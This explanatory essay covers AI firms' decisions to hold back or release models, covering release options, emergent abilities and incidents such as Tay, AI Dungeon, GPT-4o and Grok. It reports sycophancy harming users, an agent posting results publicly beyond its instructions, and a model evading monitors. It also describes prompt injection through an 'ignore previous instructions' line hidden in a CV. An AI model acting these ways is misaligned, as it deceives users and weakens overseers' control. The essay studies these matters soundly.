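# Why some firms hold back AI systems they cannot tightly constrain

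## What it means for a firm to control a technology it releases

AI companies disagree about how much control they need over a system before releasing it. Some treat control as a condition of release, and delay, scale back or drop a product if they cannot predict what it will do or how people will use it. The voice assistants of the 2010s could meet that condition fairly easily, but it is much harder to meet for general-purpose language models, which learn from very broad text and can attempt almost any task described in words.

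With older products such as Amazon's assistant Alexa, the developer fixes in advance what an added service, which Amazon calls a "skill", can do. The developer writes a list of up to 250 intents, each of which stands for one kind of request and comes with sample phrases. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* describes a travel planner with an intent named PlanMyTrip and blanks for the departure city, destination and date. When a user asks for a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday, Alexa fills in the blanks and passes them to the developer's program, which does what the developer wrote for that intent. Users can vary their wording. According to Amazon's *Design the Sample Utterances and Intents for Your Skill*, the question "How is the weather today?" will most likely reach the weather intent even if the developer never listed it. Apple sorted Siri's tasks into similar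 categories, according to its *Siri* guidelines, and Smashing Magazine's *Will SiriKit’s Intents Fit Your App?* (2018) warned developers that an app outside the current intents could not use them. A New York Times article quoted by MacStories says that these assistants understand "a finite list of questions and requests" and answer anything else by saying they cannot help.

A language model has no fixed list of commands. In a Bloomberg column that TechCentral carried in April 2023, Tim Culpan and Parmy Olson asked Siri and OpenAI's ChatGPT for a chocolate cupcake recipe. Siri returned three web links. ChatGPT wrote out the ingredients, portions and method, although no programmer had given it a recipe command. The same model would also have produced a sonnet or an answer to a tax question.

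### How a language model takes instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred steps.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections (its "weights") when it makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal this way, but they cannot rewrite its answers about medicine by editing a line in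 a file, because no single line governs them.

A firm that builds a product on a language model usually writes a passage of instructions, and its software adds the user's words, or a document, to that passage. The model receives the instructions and the added text as a single sequence of tokens. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

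Attackers once typed commands into web forms, and databases ran them. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what is typed into a form as a command. Language models have a problem that looks similar when the data they read contains instructions. David C argues that a model has nowhere to put such a guarantee, since it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which passages are data. These measures make attacks harder, but on David C's account they may never rule them out.

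No list exists of everything a language model could output, partly because there are too many possibilities. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can in principle produce 50,000 to the power of 100 different texts of 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits. Size alone would not matter much if a short rule determined the outputs, because engineers could check the rule instead. They can do this for a pocket calculator, which can also do more sums than anyone would write down, but nobody has a comparable rule for a language model.

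Developers can forecast a model's average performance well, but not its specific abilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and model size, while individual abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. A firm that had tested only the small versions would have had little warning of this jump, and a dangerous ability could appear in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the unpredictable arrival of new capabilities among the technical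 obstacles to managing risk, and says that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

A finished model can have abilities that its makers have not noticed, because an ability shows only when someone supplies an input that calls for it. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. They exploited the model's steerability, meaning how far a user can direct its output through instructions. Steerability is most of what makes a language model useful. It is easy to confuse with the firm's own control over the model, but AI Dungeon's players could steer the model more than the firm wanted.

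### Four meanings of control

People who say that a firm "controls" a model may have any of four abilities in mind.

Behaviour control is the ability to keep what a system says and does within limits the firm has set. The developer of an Alexa skill has almost complete behaviour control. Access control is the ability to decide who may use the system and for what, and to withdraw their access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) illustrates the difference with a developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would change what the model can do. Or it could vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to use the model for diagnosis, which would leave the model's abilities unchanged but reduce the number of people who could use it for that purpose.

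A firm that runs a model can try to control what users do with the output, but it sees only the request and the reply. A persuasive letter may go to a friend or to a thousand potential fraud victims. The firm can write terms of use and set conditions for other companies. Shevlane notes, for example, that OpenAI required developers who built applications on GPT-3 to conform to certain safety standards. But firms mostly enforce such rules after the fact, mainly by cutting off the customer.

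The power to correct or recall is the ability to fix a product's faults after release or withdraw it. Microsoft used this power on Tay, a chatbot that replied to people on Twitter. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount that users sent Tay deliberately offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets. Microsoft then removed the bot and apologised, which stopped the tweets but could not help people who had already read them.

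### The release options

How much of this a firm keeps depends on how it releases the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options along a scale with six levels:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the firm can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
- **Gradual or staged.** The firm releases the system in steps over a period of time.
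- **Hosted.** People use the model through an application that runs on the firm's servers.
- **Cloud or API.** Other people's programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and some firms also let customers train the model further this way.
- **Downloadable.** Users get the file of weights and run the model themselves.
- **Fully open.** The firm publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

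Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but makes risk harder to control. Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes the timing of a release more than the kind of access people end up with. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from the same scale but criticizes it for leaving every decision to the developer. It proposes graded access to advanced systems, with regulating bodies in charge of the tiers.

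A firm's control over a model depends mainly on whether it releases the weights. Hosted access, in the broad sense, covers both the application and the API, because in each case the model stays on the firm's computers. Open weights covers the two most open levels. Internal deployment is a firm's own use of a model it built, which can continue whether or not the public ever gets the model.

| Kind of control | Hosted access | Open weights | Internal deployment |
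|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour control | Partial; the firm can keep adjusting the model and its filters | Weak; users can strip out the safeguards | Partial, for the same reasons as under hosted access |
| Access control | Strong; the firm can vet, monitor and cut off users | None once copies circulate | Strong, if security holds |
| Control over what users do with the results | Weak; terms of use and the threat of cutting off service | Very weak; licence terms at most | Stronger; the users are the firm's own staff |
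| Power to correct or recall | Strong for the model, none for output already in the world | None over existing copies | Strong for the model, none for actions already taken |

The column for open weights follows from two facts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone with the weights can undo the model's safety training by retraining it on harmful examples. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have stored on their own machines, even if the big hosting sites remove the file. A host can send a fix to every user at once, but the publisher of an open model depends on users to install it. Firms do not always choose how their models are released. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman records.

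When a firm withholds a model from the public but uses it internally, for example to work on its own code, it limits who can use the model without making the model's behaviour more predictable. Fewer outsiders can also notice when something goes wrong.

### Misuse risk and behaviour risk

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. For example, fraudsters have used AI to clone the voices of executives and relatives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some of their victims were executives who authorised transfers of millions. Behaviour risk is the risk that the system does something harmful or unwanted that its user did not ask for. In one study cited in the report, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions. Behaviour risk grows when the model is an agent, which carries out a task by taking actions itself,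 such as running code or using websites, because the harm may happen before anyone can step in.

Access control mainly addresses misuse risk. A firm that vets its customers and monitors their requests can refuse a fraudster. Vetting does much less to protect a patient from a dangerous answer, because an honest patient is the kind of user the firm meant to admit. Behaviour risk calls for behaviour control, along with the power to correct the model once a fault is found. Each of these controls can sometimes address the other risk. Training a model to decline requests for phishing emails is behaviour control directed at misuse, and a developer that refuses customers who want to use its model for diagnosis is using access control to limit behaviour risk. Control over what users do with the results addresses misuse almost entirely.

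Some cases involve both misuse and behaviour risk. The recruiter with the doctored CV did not ask for a crooked result, so for the recruiter it is a behaviour risk, but the candidate intended it. Malicious users also set off Tay's tweets, but Microsoft had to apologise for Tay's conduct. Firms usually emphasise one of the two risks when they explain their caution. Solaiman and colleagues say that OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and released them in stages because of the risk of misuse, such as creating fake news and impersonating people in email.

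### The argument for holding back

The case for restraint has a simple form:

1. A firm answers for what its product does.
2. The firm cannot bound what this product does.
3. Therefore the firm should not release it yet.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a firm should not release a product whose behavior it must answer for but cannot keep within limits. Supporters of the conclusion tend to take this premise for granted. Saying "yet" also assumes that the firm can gain the missing control before releasing the product.

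People dispute almost every part of the argument, starting with responsibility. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing held that developers should be responsible for what others do with a public system, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it is unclear who should answer for an open model that somebody else has modified to do harm. The second premise depends on how tightly a firm can constrain a model's behaviour, and on whether "bound" means a guarantee or a low enough rate of failure. Advocates of access control reject the unstated premise that a firm should not release a model it cannot fully predict. They think it may do so if it can choose the users and withdraw the service. Advocates of early release object to waiting for control, because they think firms learn to control a model by watching people use it. Critics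 also ask whether one firm's restraint prevents any harm when a rival is about to release something similar. Some doubt that the argument describes what firms do, since a company may delay a product for commercial or legal reasons and still prefer to talk about control.

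## The case for holding back what cannot be constrained

In 2022, when GPT-3 was still among the leading models, Ganguli and colleagues explained why firms would keep building large language models and why releasing them would be hazardous. Firms have good reason to pay for a bigger model because they can predict that it will perform better overall, but they cannot predict its particular abilities, what people will type into it or what it will write back.

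Scaling laws account for the predictable part. A model's prediction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion. Researchers had checked this over several orders of magnitude. A firm could therefore estimate a larger model's cost, and roughly how much better it would be, before spending the money. Few research projects give investors such estimates. Ganguli and colleagues also cite prestige and scientific interest as motives for building larger models. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, firms in Israel, China, South Korea, the US and elsewhere announced a burst of models of similar size.

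The paper predicts that releases will continue. Rather than telling firms to stop, it calls for more adversarial testing, better evaluation tools and shared standards for safe release, which did not exist at the time. Supporters of holding back accept this account and add that a firm should wait until it has these tests, tools and standards.

### Whether abilities appear without warning

The best-known evidence is GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, described earlier. Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples. Small versions of DeepMind's model Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. Google's code-writing models improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% of a set of programming problems to 13% when their size next doubled. Ganguli and colleagues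 compare such jumps to a single day's weather, which is harder to forecast than a season's average.

*Emergent Abilities* became the usual name for such jumps after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined them as abilities that small models lack and large ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small ones. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p. If the marker gives credit only when all L digits are right, the score is roughly p to the power L. As p climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a leap. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25 over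 the same range. (The calculation treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits and found that it improved smoothly as the models got larger. Using more test questions, they could also see that even the smallest models did better than chance. They found that two all-or-nothing ways of marking accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests.

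Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that counting digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They list tasks on which performance still jumps when answers receive partial credit. But they also report that Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks, although gains became hard to predict above a certain size.

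*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which a skill appears, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, though performance could seem to jump when looking at single runs. They found the same split when they partly reset a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. Nobody has repeated this with the largest models, because each run costs too much. If the result holds for them, chance partly determines which skills a firm's biggest model learns in its single training run.

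Jumps and other irregularities are common in any case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging work, in which accuracy follows a simple curve as long as researchers hold the training conditions steady. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Small-Scale Experiments* and conclude that well-chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity.

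So the 2022 claim was too strong. Firms can often get a warning if they measure partial progress on the right task, but only for tasks that somebody has thought to test. Many harms are also all-or-nothing. A hacker gains little from an attack program that is nine-tenths correct, so danger can rise suddenly even when partial-credit scores rise smoothly.

### AI Dungeon

Players of AI Dungeon who used the game to reach GPT-3 had less complete access than Ganguli and colleagues suggest. Nick Walton, a cofounder of Latitude, the game's developer, posted as nickwalton00 (2020) that the older GPT-2 wrote the first passage after a player's custom prompt, to prevent "backdoor access" to OpenAI's service. Latitude had also retrained GPT-3 on text adventures, disabled some tokens and limited the model's view of the story to about the last 1,000 tokens. Walton agreed, however, that nearly the whole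 game ran on this modified GPT-3.

According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most of its customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude, the game's maker. In April 2021, a new monitoring system showed OpenAI that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude turned on a filter that flagged even phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". It also planned to have staff read flagged stories, which players had thought were private. Many players said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

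In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that its automated system wrongly banned some players, including some who had never asked for the offending text. Latitude's own training data and OpenAI's base model both contained unsafe material, so the game sometimes wrote such scenes unprompted. The episode therefore involved both misuse by players and behaviour risk from the model, and players were banned for both. This supports the view that adding controls in a hurry after release is expensive and unfair to users. It is weaker evidence that Latitude should never have launched, since the company removed the unsafe data, changed its main AI supplier and says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters.

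### An ability nobody had asked for

Ganguli and colleagues wanted to show that a model can have a harmful ability its makers never intended. They tested whether language models could predict which defendants would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which include each person's risk score from COMPAS, a commercial prediction tool, and whether the person reoffended. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants, along with a few worked examples, and asked for a prediction.

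Larger models were more accurate. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. COMPAS wrongly predicted that people would reoffend 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, that ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. But the model made fewer of these mistakes overall, wrongly flagging 30% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% for COMPAS.

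The racial comparison is open to dispute. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out the statistical objection that false positive rates can mislead unless researchers account for each group's reoffending rate. Later models also showed a different pattern. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), GPT, Llama and Mistral models overpredicted reoffending more than COMPAS or human judges did, but most for Hispanic defendants, then white, then Black. The central point does not depend on the racial comparison. Nobody had built these models to assess defendants, and a firm going through a list of intended uses would not have found that they could do it or that their predictions were biased.

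### Toxic output

Ganguli and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more toxic text, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The models came from an earlier Anthropic project, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which reports the same rise but only for models that nobody had tried to correct. Prompting a model to behave better reduced the toxicity, and so did training it to act as if that prompt were always present. When the input was toxic, both methods worked better on larger models.

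Later studies mostly found the same. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four Llama and Gemma models before and after their makers trained them to follow instructions, and toxicity fell in all four. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) found no clear answer on whether a model's size affects toxicity once it has safeguards. This part of the case for holding back has weakened the most, because the models that firms sell to the public have usually had such training. But *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that corrected Llama and Mistral models still produced some toxic output, though much less than before. A firm that trains its models this way still has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

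### When release pays

The decision comes down to a comparison. Let G be what the firm gains from release each day, n the number of uses a day, p the share of uses that fail and c the average cost to the firm of one failure. Release pays if

G > n × p × c

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Famous firm | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |
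| Failures a day | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per failure | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost a day | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Gain a day | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net result a day | Loses $4 million | Makes $900,000 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the famous firm should hold it back and the start-up should release it. The famous firm would need a failure rate below one in 5 million for release to be worthwhile, while the start-up could tolerate a rate of one in 100,000.

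Admitting fewer users would not help the famous firm much. If its gain falls in proportion to use, it still earns one cent per conversation and expects to lose five, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. It has to find customers who are less likely to cause a failure, or uses in which a failure costs less.

A failure can harm a famous firm more than an obscure one. Newspapers will report it, customers may lose trust in the firm's other products, and lawyers prefer to sue firms with money. Google's managers spoke of "reputational risk". In March 2024 The Economist's *Apple is right not to rush headlong into generative AI* defended Apple's slowness on similar grounds. The column argued that Apple is rarely first with a product and does well by learning from other companies' mistakes. By this reasoning, a firm that waits can learn from its rivals how AI fails. The column conceded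 that one of those rivals may take the market in the meantime.

A firm can also try to lower a model's failure rate by giving it a narrower job. The analyst Ben Thompson at first praised Apple for planning to have Siri answer from a user's own messages and calendar, where mistakes seemed less likely and the risk to Apple's reputation seemed small. But he had doubts in Stratechery's *Apple AI’s Platform Pivot Potential*, written after Apple delayed the features in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison had pointed out that an assistant that reads private email and acts on it is an ideal target for prompt injection. Even when a narrow job makes ordinary mistakes rarer, access to private data makes each successful attack more harmful.

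The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to what firms ought to do. First, it counts only the firm's own losses. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice is hurt just as badly if the advice came from a start-up, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage. If c included everyone's losses, much of the start-up's advantage would disappear. Second, the formula covers only the failures that the firm has thought of, so it leaves out losses from an unnoticed ability, such as the one in the reoffending experiment.

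### Harm that a firm cannot undo

Waiting has a value that the daily comparison leaves out, because a firm that waits can still release later but may be unable to undo a release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the famous firm thinks it 90% likely that its model fails once in 10 million conversations and 10% likely that it fails once in a million. The firm makes $500,000 a day at the lower rate and loses $4 million a day at the higher one. On average, release earns $50,000 a day, or $50 million over 1,000 days, so the firm seems to have a reason to go ahead.

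Suppose 100 days of testing would reveal the true rate. A firm that waits, and then releases only if the result is good, can expect to earn $405 million over the same 1,000 days. Waiting raises expected earnings so much because it avoids the one-in-ten chance of being stuck with a bad product for years.

This holds only if the firm would be stuck. If it could release the model at once and withdraw it after ten bad days, it could expect $446 million, more than it would by waiting. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument against publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies, and a weaker one against hosted access. It still matters for hosted models because withdrawing one cannot undo an insult, a leaked secret or an injury. In this example, waiting is better again if those ten days would do more than $410 million of lasting damage.

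### Liability

A firm may also be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the same site, the airline did not accept claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page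 against another.

The Air Canada ruling gives some legal support to the premise that a firm is responsible for what its product does, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. A language model would put the airline in a harder position, because the airline could be liable for sentences that nobody at the firm has read, whereas a scripted chatbot uses sentences that staff wrote and can correct. The ruling also does not settle who is liable when a user deliberately uses a model to commit a crime, because it concerned a firm's own advice to its customers.

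### The objection that every product fails sometimes

There is a good argument against requiring firms to guarantee that a model will never misbehave. Such a guarantee may be impossible to give, and nobody expects the makers of cars or kettles to foresee every accident before selling them. Those makers test a sample, estimate how often the product fails and insure themselves against the remaining failures. It is unclear whether an AI firm can sample and insure against a model's failures in the same way.

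Insurers like risks with a long record, losses that mostly strike one customer at a time and a worst case they can afford. A new model has a short record, and each update makes that record less useful. Many failures can also happen at the same time, because every customer uses the same model and a trick one person discovers can spread to thousands of others in an afternoon. Insurers still cover hacking and product recalls, which have some of the same problems, but they cap what they will pay and exclude some causes. A firm could probably insure against a model's wrong promises about refunds, because complaints would soon show how common they are and what they cost. The case for holding back is strongest for harms that are much harder to insure against, such as a model helping someone commit a serious crime.

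Sampling works when the tests resemble real use. But the wording of a request can make a model more dangerous, and some users will search for wording that makes it fail. A failure rate measured on ordinary questions does little to predict how often the model will fail for those users.

Even for ordinary questions, a firm needs many test conversations to justify release. If it tests N conversations and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by N. The start-up in the example would need 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that release is worthwhile. The famous firm would need 15 million, and people or software would have to check them all. A limited trial could supply some of these. After a full release, the famous firm's users would produce 15 million conversations in less than four hours.

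## The case for releasing in order to learn control

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment because real users quickly reveal a model's faults. It releases models early and often, watches what goes wrong, and corrects it before releasing something stronger. On this view, a firm learns to control a model by letting people use it, and may wait a long time and learn little if it insists on control before release.

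### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers through an API in June 2020 and described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Its staff had prepared for political disinformation and, with the code-writing model Codex, for malware. They stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

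OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading texts. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. Academic tests were also of little help, because they often failed to reflect the misuse OpenAI was seeing.

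OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages. It began with a private trial, limited each customer's usage, reviewed what customers were building, and dropped the waiting list only when it believed it could detect misuse. It also said that its lessons applied mainly to models offered through an API, and that some models would need more study before release than others.

In 2023 OpenAI extended the argument from what a firm learns to what society learns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted people and governments to get used to weaker systems while the stakes were low, so that they would face fewer "one shot to get it right" decisions. That April, in *Our approach to AI safety*, it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", although it had just spent more than six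 months making GPT-4 safer before release. By this reasoning, delaying a release denies the public the product and also keeps the firm from learning from its use.

A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases the policy on the view that AI will progress steadily. OpenAI now expects that a firm can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If AI instead leapt suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, a firm could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. Research on emergent abilities supports the expectation of steady progress only in part, because some skills improve smoothly and others do not.

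Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, rejected this account of GPT-2. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), he had worked on the release and said it was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, iterative deployment has always allowed a firm to hold a model back for a while. Its supporters and the advocates of caution would then disagree mainly about how long each step should last and what evidence a firm should need before taking the next.

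### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society could easily change it but does not know what to change, because the effects appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

OpenAI's cap on long answers illustrates the first half of the dilemma, and ChatGPT's later history illustrates the second. By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year before. A firm can replace a hosted model in a day, but replacing what people have come to rely on it for is harder.

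Both sides can therefore cite Collingridge in support. Advocates of early release say that nobody will discover the technology's effects until people use it, so they should start using it while it is still easy to change. Advocates of waiting reply that a product with hundreds of millions of users is already hard to change, so firms should be cautious before launch.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended keeping decisions correctable by choosing flexible designs, moving in small steps, and favouring technologies whose mistakes appear quickly and are inexpensive to fix. Hosted access fits this advice well, unlike open weights, and fits it better when the launch is gradual than when it reaches everyone at once.

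Suppose a model fails 100 times a day when everyone has it, and the firm needs ten failures to notice a fault and then a day to fix it. After a full launch, the model fails ten times in the first two and a half hours and another 100 times during the repair, so the firm fixes the fault in just over a day, after 110 failures. If the firm starts with 1% of its users, the model fails once a day. The firm then takes ten days to notice the fault and one more to fix it, with 11 failures in all. The gradual launch does a tenth of the harm, but the firm takes ten times as long to find and fix the fault.

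A gradual launch prevents only the failures that would otherwise happen between noticing a fault and fixing it. The firm still needs earlier failures to notice the fault, so if one failure would be a catastrophe, launching gradually does not make this way of learning acceptable.

### Tay, GPT-4o and Grok

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot built for people aged 18 to 24, in March 2016. It deactivated the bot within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Some of the tweets denied the Holocaust. Microsoft later blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, so its preparations had evidently missed what hostile users could do together.

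Microsoft took Tay off Twitter for the foreseeable future, but withdrawing a chatbot does not show a firm how to build one that can withstand hostile users. Other firms, including Google, mainly learned from Tay to be warier of releasing chatbots at all.

The failure of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, was less obvious. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery, and the model began to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

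The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had not tested it for flattery before launch, although its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users had liked it. By Sunday the flattery was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

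In the meantime, the model had given some dangerous answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Someone who really had the disorder could have received the same reply.

The episode supports the claim that laboratory tests miss things, but it fits poorly with the claim that release reveals them. OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem beforehand. User feedback had helped to cause the problem, and in the trial with real users, itself a small release, it helped to hide the problem because people enjoy flattery.

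OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Sycophancy remained a wider problem, however. Willison quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic that its model Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures are for a rival's model, so they do not show whether OpenAI's remedy lasted.

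In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages that praised Hitler. According to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the cause was an update on 7 July that restored some discarded instructions, changing how Grok interpreted people's posts. On this account, the fault was in the software around the model, so tests of the model alone would not have found it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

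Musk suggested a deeper cause in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, xAI had removed the trigger and left the underlying problem to be fixed in a later model.

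The next version, Grok 4, also failed within days. It had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had adjusted the instructions again. The company could switch off the earlier bot but could not remove what people had published about it, and that material contributed to Grok 4's failure.

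### What the policy depends on

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI could each act within days because they ran the model themselves, the public could see the bad output, and most of the harm was recoverable. Iterative deployment needs all three conditions, but open weights and agents weaken each of them.

A firm that publishes a model's weights can no longer control access to it, so there is no limit on how long a full repair may take. OpenAI advises developers to consider, before sharing weights, how a malicious person might modify the model. A firm can switch off an agent it hosts, but the agent's actions take effect elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to report its results only on an internal chat service but also posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people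 had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This was harmless, but it would not have been if the agent had posted customers' data.

The firm also has to find out about faults. People share screenshots of slurs and absurd compliments, but the publisher of an open model sees none of the conversations and learns of a fault only if somebody reports it. Faults in agents can also be hard to notice. OpenAI found that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so it built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the agent.

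Such monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and that reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions. Even so, a drop in flags is less reassuring when the model is better at avoiding them.

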